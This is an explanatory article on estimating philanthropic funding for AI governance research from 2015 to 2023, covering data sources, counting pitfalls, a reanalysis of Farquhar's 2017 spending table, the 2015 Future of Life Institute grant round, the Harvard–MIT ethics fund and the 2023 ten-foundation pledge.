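# Estimating philanthropic spending on AI governance research, 2015 to 2023

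## What counts as AI governance funding, and where the figures come from

AI governance research is the study of the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Political scientists, lawyers, economists, philosophers and some computer scientists do this work, mostly at universities, think tanks and small nonprofits. Private foundations and wealthy individuals began to fund it in the mid-2010s, when much of the research was called "AI strategy". No statistical office tracks their giving, so estimates for 2015 to 2023 must rely on records that funders, tax authorities, data companies and volunteers keep for other purposes.

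Published estimates differ a great deal. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of events and grants posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, puts governance funding at $0.4 million in 2018 and lists a single governance grant of $55 million in 2019, which founded a policy centre at Georgetown University. Because the field is small, one large grant can change the yearly total this much. But most of the spread between estimates comes from compilers' choices about which work counts as governance, whose money to include, and which year to record it in.

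The total depends on whose money is counted. The dataset's individually listed grants, which run to 2025 and cover all of AI safety, come to $763.6 million. About $339 million of that is from government bodies, some of it announced programme budgets rather than grants, and another $9 million is from an industry fund. That leaves about $415 million from philanthropy, and the share that went to governance before 2024 still has to be worked out.

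### Governance, safety and ethics

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest funder of the field in these years. *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, which Muehlhauser wrote for the funder in 2020, defines AI governance broadly, as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that will affect how AI turns out for society. It divides the work into research, which improves understanding of what good governance would be, and "practice and influence", which tries to get companies and governments to adopt it. Many of the funder's grants pay for both. Despite this broad definition, the funder's purpose was to improve the outcome of "transformative AI", software with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Most people who work on AI governance do not share that focus, so a tally that relies on Open Philanthropy's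 records covers one part of the field very well and the rest hardly at all.

Technical AI safety is research, mostly in computer science, on making AI systems reliable and keeping them to their intended aims. AI ethics is work on the present harms of AI, such as bias, opacity, surveillance and loss of rights. The three fields are easy to tell apart on paper. Recipients that look typical are the Centre for the Governance of AI for governance, Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley for technical safety, and Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute for ethics.

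None of the three fits neatly into one category. Staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI helped write *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), a survey that defines its subject as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. Its examples include ways to verify where a chip is located and ways for outsiders to audit a model without seeing its insides. The survey counts this engineering as part of governance because the work does not aim directly at making AI systems safer. The boundary therefore depends on purpose, which a grant title rarely reveals. The Berkeley centre has the opposite problem. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists it under "value learning", which it groups with philosophy and strategy and separates from technical safety. Gebru's institute set out in 2022 to launch a "Slow AI" movement, and an argument about how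 fast companies should build AI is hard to separate from an argument about governance.

Some funding also crosses category boundaries. Muehlhauser's list of results from his governance programme includes funding for papers on how to gain high assurance that advanced AI systems will work as intended. Training grants are also hard to classify. Open Philanthropy recommended $846,265 for the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which builds up the academic study of AI law and policy. Some compilers would count that grant as governance funding. Others have a separate category for field-building (fellowships, training, careers advice and networks) and would exclude the grant from their governance figure.

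For philanthropy, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, is the most useful guide. It begins by separating AI as a tool of philanthropy from AI as its subject. A charity that uses machine learning to predict who will donate, track wildlife or read medical scans treats AI as a tool, while a foundation that funds research on algorithmic discrimination or arms races between states treats it as the subject. Governance research belongs entirely to the second category, but grants of both kinds have "artificial intelligence" in their descriptions, so a keyword search will include grants that use AI as a tool unless someone removes them by hand.

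Campos and Schiff distinguish two communities within AI. The ethics community grew out of engineering ethics, computing ethics and neighbouring fields, and concerns about autonomous weapons, job losses and algorithmic bias drove it between 2000 and 2020. The extreme-risk community focuses on catastrophes, up to human extinction, and has roots in effective altruism and the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on the danger of superhuman AI. It began with technical questions and shifted much of its attention to policy after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The two groups share many concerns, including privacy, manipulation, misinformation and the need for independent audits. Campos and Schiff warn that this sketch oversimplifies and will misdescribe many people and organisations. They also relay a proposal by Carina Prunkl and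 Jess Whittlestone to replace the single division with several separate questions, such as whether someone cares about present or future impacts, and about extreme risks or risks of every size.

Evidence on research papers supports both the split and the warning. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and kept 6,442 papers that matched safety or ethics keywords and passed a check by a language model. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety words, 2,959 matched only ethics words, and 609 matched both. More than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one community, but 51 percent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. Foundations fund people and institutions, so grants are probably harder to sort than these paper counts suggest.

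That study has no separate category for governance. Roytburg and Miller mention institutional governance and regulatory oversight among the remedies that the ethics side favours, while Campos and Schiff write that people often associate the extreme-risk side with "AI governance and AI safety". A compiler could count a policy institute under either ethics or extreme risk, depending on the scheme used, which matters for any comparison between governance and ethics funding.

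### Award, payment and spending

An award is the sum a funder approves, a payment is money that reaches the recipient, and spending is money the recipient uses. For example, a foundation might approve $3 million in November 2020 for three years of governance research at a university centre, then pay $1 million every January from 2021 to 2023. If the centre starts slowly because it needs time to hire, it might not use the last of the money until 2024.

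| Year | Award | Payment | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $3.0 million | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 0 | $1.0 million | $0.4 million |
| 2022 | 0 | $1.0 million | $0.9 million |
| 2023 | 0 | $1.0 million | $1.1 million |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | $0.6 million |

Every column adds up to $3 million, but the timing differs. Awards peak in 2020 and then collapse, while spending grows every year to 2023. A compiler who stops at 2023 records only $2.4 million of that spending. "Funding in 2021" could correctly be given as nothing, $1 million or $0.4 million, depending on the column used.

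The gap between approval and first payment is usually short. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* gives 2024 medians of 22 days for American nonprofits, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities abroad. A delay this short moves a payment into the next year only when the grant is approved late in the year. Multi-year grants distort annual totals far more, because the whole sum is usually recorded in the year of approval.

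Regranting, in which an organisation passes on money it received from another funder, adds a different error, double counting. In an example from outside AI, Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, gave $20 million over four years to the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which makes its own grants. Adding that $20 million to the grants the fund makes with it would give a total of up to $40 million, though the donors gave only $20 million. Money should be counted either where it starts or where it ends up, but not both, which is hard to do when one list comes from donors and another from recipients.

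### Five places to look

**Funders' own grant databases** are the best single source because they usually name the recipient, amount, date and purpose. The Carnegie Corporation's *Grants Database* also gives each grant's duration, so a compiler can spread an award over its years. Coefficient Giving publishes the vast majority of its grants within a few months, grouping some similar ones together, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. An older version of the policy, Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, listed reasons for leaving a grant out, including that it funded work on contentious political issues, where publicity might help a grantee's opponents. That reason is directly relevant to governance, so the few missing grants may well be for policy work more often than for technical research.

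Labels are a bigger weakness in the data than coverage. Funders sort grants into focus areas that suit their own staff, and these often don't include "AI governance." Regranting funds can be even less specific. When a reader of the *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 Grant Recommendations* asked how the fund divided its money between causes, the reply was that no good breakdown existed at the time.

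The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires every US private foundation, typically a charity with one donor or family behind it, to file a tax return called Form 990-PF each year. Most other tax-exempt organisations file Form 990. Foundations must make their returns public. According to the *Instructions for Form 990-PF* (2026) from the IRS, the US tax agency, line 3a of the form lists grants the foundation paid during the year, and line 3b lists grants it approved during the year but had not paid by the end of it.

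Lines 3a and 3b match the distinction between payment and award, so adding them together can count the same grant twice. The invented grant would appear as $3 million on line 3b of the 2020 return and as $1 million on line 3a of each of the next three returns. Adding both lines over the four years gives $6 million, twice the size of the grant. The instructions also ask for the purpose of each grant and rule out bare entries like "grant" or "contribution", but they accept wording as short as "for fellowships", which doesn't show whether the grant funded AI governance.

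Returns also appear late. A foundation that follows the calendar year files by 15 May of the next year, and Tax990's *Understanding Form 990-PF* notes that it can get six more months by filing another form. A payment made in January 2023 might not appear in a return until November 2024. Other foundations use a fiscal year that straddles two calendar years, so their "2022" can include payments made in 2023. Form 990 gives the income and size of nonprofits that receive grants, such as think tanks, so it can be used to check what donors say they gave.

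Candid, the US nonprofit formed in 2019 from GuideStar and the Foundation Center, combines grant records from tax agencies, funders, websites and the news in one database. Its *Grants data fact sheet* reports about three million grants a year, worth more than $180 billion. If a funder supplies a complete list of its grants, Candid uses that instead of the tax return, to avoid listing a grant twice. Most amounts are payments, but where funders report awards, Candid records the full value in the same column, in the year of approval. A five-year, $5 million grant approved in 2020 therefore appears as $5 million in 2020.

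Candid also corrects its totals for regranting by removing grants to any organisation that is itself listed as a grantmaker. This could exclude the core funding of a think tank that runs a small fellowship scheme and reports its grants. Candid assigns subject codes using the text that funders supply, and gives vaguely worded grants the codes of their recipients. It expects US data to be complete about two years after a year ends, so the 2023 records would have been complete only around the end of 2025. Estimates made before then will probably understate spending in the last year or two.

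**Announcements** are the earliest source and need the most caution. A pledge is a promise of future giving, and it may include grants that the donor had already planned. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* contrasts the roughly $160 million that the FTX Future Fund pledged at its launch in 2022 with the $18.7 million traceable by name to AI safety before the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund. This comparison overstates the gap because the fund also supported other causes, and the dataset's own text mentions an estimate of $32 million. Some of the fund's recipients had to return money, so even its payments were not all final.

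**Community tallies** are spreadsheets and datasets that volunteers assemble from all the sources above. They are often the only place where someone has tried to separate governance from technical work, though one or two people decide how each grant or group is labelled. The better ones include their rules. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* keeps grants to named recipients apart from funders' annual totals, because adding them would count the same dollars twice. Open Philanthropy's total is $176.8 million on the first basis and $304.5 million on the second. Completeness is harder to judge. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts organisations and classes governance and advocacy as "non-technical" work. In the discussion under it, a reader suggested that dozens of groups were missing, and the compiler agreed to add some that the search had not found. Volunteers also find recent grants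 more easily than old ones, which makes growth look steeper than it was.

### Money that leaves little trace

Some giving is missing from all five sources or appears in them under the wrong name. In AI governance, the most important case is the donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that a donor pays into and later recommends grants from. The charity makes the grants, so its tax return lists them with those of its other donors and does not show who recommended each one. *Governance*, published by Open Philanthropy, lists donor-advised funds and the Good Ventures Foundation among the vehicles that most commonly award the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Looking only at the foundation's return would therefore be misleading. Impala, a commercial database, shows about four Good Ventures grants in 2018, totaling $99.3 million. Such databases contain errors, but this is roughly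 what one would expect if the foundation gave a few large sums to another charity to distribute.

Spending is also hard to assign to a year. A private foundation has to distribute about 5 percent of its investment assets a year, but accounts at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, one of the charities that pay Open Philanthropy's grants, have no minimum payout, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site. Money can therefore leave a foundation's books in one year and reach a researcher several years later, and a compiler who counts both transfers counts it twice.

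The IRS treats limited liability companies as ordinary businesses and does not list them among those who must file Form 990-PF. If a private foundation wholly owns such a company, the foundation's return may include the company's figures, but a wealthy person who gives directly through a company publishes only what they choose to. The problem is milder with Open Philanthropy's own company, which employs the staff who choose the grants and generally recommends them to other bodies, which pay. A search of tax records for "Open Philanthropy" as the payer will therefore miss most of the giving that people associate with that name.

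Donors can stay anonymous more easily by giving to a think tank than to a foundation. GrantPipe's *Form 990-PF Private Foundations Guide* explains that a foundation must disclose the names of its large contributors, while the public copy of a charity's return omits them. A governance institute's public return can therefore show how much it received in donations in 2022 but not who gave the money.

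Funders outside the United States don't file these forms unless they have an American arm. Candid relies on those funders or on partner organisations to report their grants, and it describes its foreign data as "an unknown portion" of foreign giving. In Britain, 360Giving's *Useful information before you start* explains how funders can publish their grants in a common format and add them to a shared registry, which covers only the funders that choose to do so. Any estimate that starts from American records is therefore likely to understate European funding for AI governance, by an amount that nobody has measured.

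General support grants are visible in the records, but they aren't tied to a project, so the compiler has to guess what share served governance research. Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, $2.5 million to spend at its president's discretion. He put it into a technology policy training programme and a research fund on emerging technology and security, and the AI share could be most of the sum or much less. Gifts to university centres are even harder to divide, because they may pay for doctoral students who work on several topics, and the university takes a share for its buildings and administration. Coefficient Giving caps that share at 10 percent of direct costs for universities, according to its *Public Frequently Asked Questions*. This allows up to about $273,000 for overheads on a $3 million grant, even when every researcher on the project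 works on AI governance full time.

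## Sebastian Farquhar's spending table for 2014 to 2017

In February 2017 Sebastian Farquhar made the first attempt to split AI safety spending by type of work. His post, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), appeared on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity that promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the uses of money and time that do the most good. He wanted to count money when the work was done, so he added up organisations' yearly budgets instead of the grants funders had announced. Where he knew only the size of a grant, he guessed how fast the recipient would spend it.

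Farquhar counted only groups explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, the danger that AI far more capable than people could destroy humanity or its prospects. He picked projects that described themselves this way or that people in the field pointed out to him. The table leaves out mainstream computer science research on verification or transparency, as well as anyone who worked on near-term AI policy. It therefore covers the budgets of one community, and its closest category to governance is "AI strategy". The last two rows below were added to his table and are calculated from his figures.

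| $ million | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 | 5.66 |
| of which companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| AI strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| AI ethics | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | not given |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |
| Strategy as share of total | 46% | 28% | 23% | 24% |
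| Strategy share without companies | 46% | 36% | 30% | 31% |

Strategy's share of spending halved in two years from 46 percent in 2014, because technical spending grew almost fivefold while strategy spending nearly doubled. The 2014 share is a weak baseline, since that year's column contains only two organisations: the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, with $0.80 million, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with $0.95 million. Farquhar counted all of the Oxford money as strategy, although he mentions that the Oxford group also did a little technical work.

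Part of the fall has nothing to do with philanthropy. From 2015 the table includes safety researchers at Google DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI, whose employers mostly paid them out of company money. Without the companies, strategy's share falls to 30 percent in 2016 instead of 23. (This is slightly too strict, since OpenAI was then a nonprofit that lived on donations, but its line is only $0.45 million in 2016.)

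Farquhar thought that non-technical work lagged because nobody had a clear method for training people to do it, and he suggested a master's or doctoral course in AI strategy. He called these views tentative. He forecast that in 2017 spending on strategy would grow by 43 percent and spending on technical work by 21 percent, which would have ended the lag, at least for a year. However, the Future of Humanity Institute's expected growth accounts for $0.60 million of the $0.64 million increase in strategy.

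### How the yearly figures came about

The version of the post on the effective altruism forum links to a data sheet with 45 rows, one for each programme, and a source for most of the budgets. The sources vary a lot in quality. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's figures come from its published fundraising plans. The Future of Humanity Institute's come from a conversation. For a new team at Yale on the global politics of AI, with $0.02 million in 2016 and $0.10 million in 2017, the source is given as "Guess". (The team's leader, Allan Dafoe, went on to found the Centre for the Governance of AI.)

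The Oxford conversation matters most because the Future of Humanity Institute and the new strategy centre it hosted account for $1.20 million of the $1.50 million listed for strategy in 2016, and $1.80 million of the $2.14 million in 2017. An error in one institute's budget could therefore substantially change the strategy total.

When only part of an organisation's work concerned AI safety, Farquhar estimated the fraction from the mix of its projects. The sheet has no column for these fractions, so others can't check or reproduce his estimates.

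For companies, Farquhar estimated how much time each researcher spent on safety by talking to some of them and to people outside the companies. He then multiplied that time by $300,000 a year for salary, overheads and computing. The result for DeepMind in 2016 is $1.00 million, or a little over three people for the full year. But according to his post, the team had three to four people at the end of 2016, most of whom had only just arrived, so actual spending that year was probably well below $1 million. The table also lists $0.15 million for OpenAI in 2015, equal to half a year of one researcher's time, although OpenAI was founded that December. Both errors inflate technical spending and lower strategy's share of the total.

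Technical spending can also rise a lot while the amount of research hardly changes. Farquhar notes that a lightly funded nonprofit researcher who moved to OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much in his model, and several people had made such a move. Strategy researchers had no comparable employers to go to in 2016, so these moves did not inflate the strategy figure.

### The Musk grant round as a counting problem

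Much of the growth in 2016 came from one round of grants. In January 2015 Elon Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported that most of the money was for technical research and the rest for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER 2015). Nearly 300 teams applied, and on 1 July 2015 the institute announced 37 winners.

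Sources differ even on the size of this round. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports about $7 million for the 37 teams and another $4 million held back for later. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* includes both amounts in its headline figure. The institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million, but the 37 amounts it lists add up to $6,704,830. The institute's current web page for the round, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.

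Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000 to the round, explains most of the discrepancy. Musk's share was capped at $6 million, and the institute had to pay it out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Some projects ran for only one or two years, so it was nearly impossible to use the full amount. Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's contribution add up to $7.19 million, so the $7.1 million in the annual report is probably the money available, and the $6.7 million is probably the total of the grants the institute planned. The gap between $6.7 million and $6.5 million remains unexplained, though one or two reduced or cancelled grants would be enough to account for it.

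Money from the round also passed through several organisations. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI strategy. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes it as £1 million from the Future of Life Institute, funded by Musk and Open Philanthropy. Adding up Open Philanthropy's grants, the Future of Life Institute's grants and Oxford's income would count some of this money three times. Farquhar avoided that by listing the centre once, as a project of the Future of Humanity Institute.

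Farquhar probably missed a smaller case of double counting. The sheet has a row for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's whole technical budget in 2016, $1.75 million, and another for the $0.09 million it was due to use that year from its Future of Life Institute grant. Unless the budget excluded the grant, the second row counts money already in the first. Farquhar did warn that some double counting might remain. Tax records would be little help here, because the Future of Life Institute made its grants through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

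#### When the grantees spent the money

Farquhar assumed that the grant winners spent none of their money in 2015, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. He reasoned that grants take months to get through university bureaucracies. He made an exception for the Oxford and Cambridge centre, listing $0.13 million for 2015 and $0.50 million for each of the next two years, as if it had started in October 2015.

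The institute paid out much earlier than this. According to its annual report, it spent $2.9 million in 2015, of which 89 percent, about $2.6 million, went to research grants, mostly as first instalments for longer projects. Those grants were 38 percent of the $6.7 million awarded. This is close to Farquhar's 37 percent, which suggests that he used the institute's payment schedule but moved it a year later.

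Some recipients planned to start sooner. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, explains that AI Impacts, a project that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, would use its $49,310 in the year to September 2016. On Farquhar's schedule, almost two-thirds of that money was still unspent at the end of 2016. The sum is tiny, but a schedule that spreads every grant over three years doesn't suit a one-year grant.

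The assumed lag has a large effect on the totals. If the grantees had spent each instalment in the year the institute paid it, and the centre's figures stayed the same, total spending would rise from $3.28 million to about $5.1 million in 2015 and fall from $6.56 million to about $6.3 million in 2016. Spending would then grow by about a quarter between the two years instead of doubling. Strategy's share in 2015 would fall from 28 to 24 percent, so nearly all of its decline would take place in a single year. Farquhar's version is closer to what he set out to measure, since universities do hire slowly, and he calls the lag a significant assumption. The true figures are probably between the two versions.

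Recording the awards instead would not solve the problem. Open Philanthropy explained in a later review that the institute had issued its "multi-year" grants as a series of one-year grants because of the way Musk's money arrived. An entry of $6.7 million in 2015 would therefore record what the institute planned to award over three years.

#### Which grants were for governance

The 37 grants are even harder to classify. Open Philanthropy's review lists six projects as policy or strategy, while Farquhar's sheet lists eight under strategy. Compared with the institute's list, his sheet omits three of the 37 grants, all of them on policy.

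| Project | Award | Farquhar's category |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford and Cambridge strategy centre | $1,500,000 | Strategy |
| AI threats to the financial system (Michigan) | $200,000 | Strategy |
| Mechanism design for AI architectures (Harvard) | $200,000 | Strategy |
| Workshops on control and responsible innovation (Yale and the Hastings Center) | $180,000 | Outreach |
| Autonomous weapons and human control (Denver) | $136,918 | Left out |
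| Code of ethics for AI research (Oxford) | $125,000 | Ethics |
| Regulation of autonomous agents (The New School) | $116,974 | Left out |
| Optimal transition to the AI economy (Stanford) | $76,318 | Strategy |
| Summit on AI and the future of work (Rice) | $69,000 | Left out |

The New School project is clearly governance research. It studied who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm, and according to its abstract it would produce a book with policy recommendations. Farquhar may have dropped it and the two others under his rule against near-term policy, but that rule should also have excluded the Michigan project, which is about trading bots that were already operating in financial markets. The Harvard project belongs under strategy only loosely, because it applies the economics of incentives to the design of systems with many AIs, and a computer scientist would call most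 of it technical.

A strict count of governance research in the round might include the centre, the weapons and liability projects, and the Stanford study of tax policy, which total $1.8 million, or 27 percent of the round. A generous count would include everything in Farquhar's strategy category, the three missing grants, the workshops, and the code of ethics, which total $2.9 million, or 43 percent.

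The two kinds of error nearly cancel in the strategy line. Including the three missing grants would add $0.12 million in 2016 on Farquhar's schedule, while a stricter compiler would remove about $0.15 million for the Harvard and Michigan projects and a small Cornell study of computational complexity.

### Mistakes in the published version

Farquhar writes that strategy budgets grew by about 20 percent in 2016, but his table shows an increase from $0.93 million to $1.50 million, or 61 percent. The two Oxford rows alone grew by 29 percent, so they don't explain the 20 percent figure either. It may come from an earlier draft of the table. The figure appears in the text of 1 February, in the forum version that Farquhar updated on 7 February after comments from a colleague, and in the copy that AI Impacts (2017) posted on 20 February. Farquhar is still right that strategy grew more slowly than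 technical work in 2016, since technical spending grew by 98 percent.

The total for 2017 is $9.09 million in the table and $10.5 million in the charts. Farquhar had no budget figure for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, so he left its 2017 entry open in the table and assumed $1 million in the charts. Neither the post nor the sheet accounts for the other $0.4 million of the difference. Strategy's share is 24 percent of the lower total and 20 percent of the higher one. Later compilers used the lower total. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, for example, cites about $9 million.

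A more serious mistake is that Farquhar almost certainly swapped the labels for ethics and outreach. In the data sheet, the ethics rows for 2017 are $0.50 million for Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, $0.50 million for a new programme at Carnegie Mellon University, and about $0.10 million from two Future of Life Institute grants. These add up to $1.10 million, the published figure for outreach, while the outreach rows add up to $0.16 million, the published figure for ethics. The 2016 figures are reversed in the same way. The ethics line should read $0.17 million in 2016 and $1.10 million in 2017. His forecast for strategy is thirteen times his forecast for ethics in the published table, but about twice with the labels corrected.

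The post refers to more than 50 organisations with AI safety programmes in 2016, and a commenter on the forum asked for the list. The data sheet comes closest to one, but its 45 rows contain only 33 different names. Stanford, for example, appears four times and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute three times. At least four of the names, including the Future of Humanity Institute, are centres within universities or institutes that have their own rows.

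The table may include the grant that funded it. Farquhar thanks the Future of Life Institute for funding the project behind the post. His charity's only grant in the institute's 2015 round, which he counted under strategy, was $119,670 for a model of which AI safety work should be funded.

Even after every correction, the strategy and ethics lines give only a lower bound on spending in the wider field, because Farquhar deliberately left out near-term AI policy. He mentions in the post a $27 million centre that the MIT Media Lab had just announced, three times the table's total for 2017, but the sheet has no row for it.

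## AI ethics pledges in 2017 and 2023

The $27 million centre that Farquhar left out was a fund for work on the ethics and governance of AI, run from Harvard and MIT. Donors to AI ethics usually announce a sum and a purpose together, and news outlets repeat the sum. To use it in an estimate, a compiler has to find the grants behind it, the years they cover and the share that went to governance. Later documents provide most of this information for the 2017 fund, but almost none of it for the $200 million that ten American foundations announced in 2023.

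### The Harvard and MIT fund

The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund started on 10 January 2017 with $27 million, according to the Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ*. The technology news site GeekWire reported pledges of $10 million each from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar; $5 million from the Knight Foundation; and $1 million each from the Hewlett Foundation and the investor James Pallotta. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society were the "anchor institutions", and the Miami Foundation held the money and administered the fund.

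Five years later, *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022) put the total at $26 million. The report assessed what had by then become the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. The Miami Foundation hired the consultancy that wrote it, and the Knight Foundation published it. Its list of donors omits Pallotta, whose $1 million accounts for the whole difference from the earlier total. He was still listed in July 2017, so he may have withdrawn or paid late, or the evaluators may have missed him.

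The 2022 evaluation also attributes Omidyar's $10 million to Luminate, a different organisation from the same philanthropic group. A compiler who combined it with the 2017 announcement could easily count that $10 million twice.

Only part of the money is easy to trace from the donors' side. The announcement lists Hoffman and Pallotta, who promised $11 million between them, as individuals, who don't have to publish their gifts. Hewlett's share is in its online database. The entry, Hewlett Foundation's *The Miami Foundation* (2017), shows $1 million awarded on 7 August 2017 for 12 months. That was seven months after the launch and four weeks after the fund announced its first grants. The recipient is the Miami Foundation, so this is a case of regranting.

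#### Where the money went

Etulain and colleagues report that the fund awarded $23,325,884 to 39 grantees between 2017 and 2022, about $2.7 million less than the $26 million raised. Running costs probably explain some of the difference, since the fund had its own director.

| Route | Awards | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly grants to the Berkman Klein Center | 3 | $8,314,773 | 36% |
| Yearly grants to the MIT Media Lab | 2 | $6,167,663 | 26% |
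| Grants to organisations the director or the anchors knew | 29 | $8,093,448 | 35% |
| Open call on AI and the news | 7 | $750,000 | 3% |

The two anchors received 62 percent of the money and helped find the recipients of most of the rest. Universities received 80 percent in all. Only six of the 39 grantees were outside the United States, and the evaluators thought the fund could have done more to reach beyond well-known American institutions.

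The evaluation also gives an amount for almost every grantee, so the total can be checked. It lists two grants for a conference on disinformation at $400,000 each, which brings the sum to $23,665,987, or $340,103 more than the stated total. If the two grants came to $400,000 together, the sum is $59,897 less than the stated total. The list also has no entry for the University of Utah, although the evaluators credit Utah elsewhere with a tool for testing whether algorithms are fair. A grant of about $60,000 to Utah would close the gap, so "each" is probably a mistake and the other amounts are probably right.

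The fund's early announcements are also consistent with the evaluators' list. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* describes a first round for nine organisations, with $5.9 million for the two anchors and $1.7 million for the other seven. Omidyar Network (2017) dates the round to 10 July. The evaluators list $1.86 million for those seven organisations over the fund's life, so they received little after the first round.

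The evaluators date nine of the fund's grants to 2017, 15 to 2018 and 14 to 2019, with one undated. The number of projects under way peaked at 32 in 2019, and the last one ended in 2022. A series based on award dates would therefore show the fund finishing in 2019, three years before the last project ended.

#### Ethics or governance

The fund has both words in its name, so a compiler who sorts by title could put all $23.3 million under either heading. Sorting by grantee gives a much smaller governance figure. A narrow count would include only groups whose main work under the grant was research on the law, policy or oversight of AI:

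| Grantee | Work | Award |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now, New York University | Impact assessments for public agencies that use algorithms | $662,000 |
| Oxford Internet Institute | Governance of emerging technologies | $365,000 |
| Harvard Law School's programme on armed conflict | International law on AI in war | $280,685 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Opinions and forecasts of AI experts | $250,000 |
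| New America | Chinese policy on AI and the internet | $250,000 |
| Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics | Oversight of emerging technologies | $120,000 |

These come to $1.93 million, or 8 percent of the fund. Adding the Berkman Klein Center raises the figure to $10.2 million, or 44 percent. The center spent its money on AI and human rights work, primers on driverless cars for policymakers and a forum for state attorneys general, but also on fellowships, university courses and an art project. The evaluators give one amount for all of it. Research spending is also hard to isolate, because 34 of the 39 grantees did research or pilot projects and 28 worked in more than one of the fund's three areas of activity.

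Some grants fit neither heading well. The fund gave $700,000 to Harvard's Shorenstein Center for research on media manipulation and $275,000 to the University of Regina for experiments on misinformation in social media. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which is clearly a governance organisation, received $250,000 from what most people would call an ethics fund.

The choice of heading can reverse a comparison. With the labels corrected, Farquhar forecast $2.14 million for AI strategy in 2017, his closest category to governance, and $1.10 million for ethics. A reasonable guess is that the fund's grantees used half of the $7.6 million first round by the end of that year, since the grants came in July and the Media Lab wrote its first final report a year later. The extra $3.8 million would change the result as follows.

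| Treatment of the $3.8 million | Governance | Ethics | Larger field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as Farquhar did | $2.14 million | $1.10 million | Governance, 1.9 times |
| All under ethics | $2.14 million | $4.90 million | Ethics, 2.3 times |
| All under governance | $5.94 million | $1.10 million | Governance, 5.4 times |
| 44 percent under governance | $3.81 million | $3.23 million | Governance, 1.2 times |

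These rows include a little double counting. Farquhar's ethics line already contains the budget of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which also received $252,291 in the fund's first round. The error is far too small to affect the order.

### The $200 million pledge of November 2023

On 1 November 2023, while in Britain for an AI safety summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists the funders as the Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Kapor, Mozilla and Heising-Simons foundations, the Open Society Foundations, the Wallace Global Fund, Democracy Fund and Omidyar Network.

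The sum is almost nine times what the Harvard and MIT fund awarded in total. The foundations set five aims for the money: to protect democracy and rights, to encourage innovation in the public interest, to help workers thrive as AI changes their jobs, to make AI and the companies behind it more transparent and accountable, and to support international rules.

Governance research fits several of these aims but makes up only part of each. The joint press release, the Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*, mentions policy frameworks and research on discrimination alongside computer science education reform, advocacy and election protection. The foundations did not publish how they divided the money among the aims. The MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* (2023) describes the whole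 initiative as one on AI governance, while Beasley (2023), in *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*, classifies the same money as ethics funding.

#### Was it new money?

The foundations' own wording suggests that the $200 million announced in 2023 was mostly not new money. According to MacArthur, the participants "are already investing more than $200 million" towards the five aims, and further action would follow. The joint release describes ongoing work that builds on years of investment. Cino and Perkins (2023) wrote in *Philanthropies Launch $200 Million Initiative to Support Responsible Use and Innovation* that their foundation, Heising-Simons, had joined "as part of its grantmaking" on technology and society.

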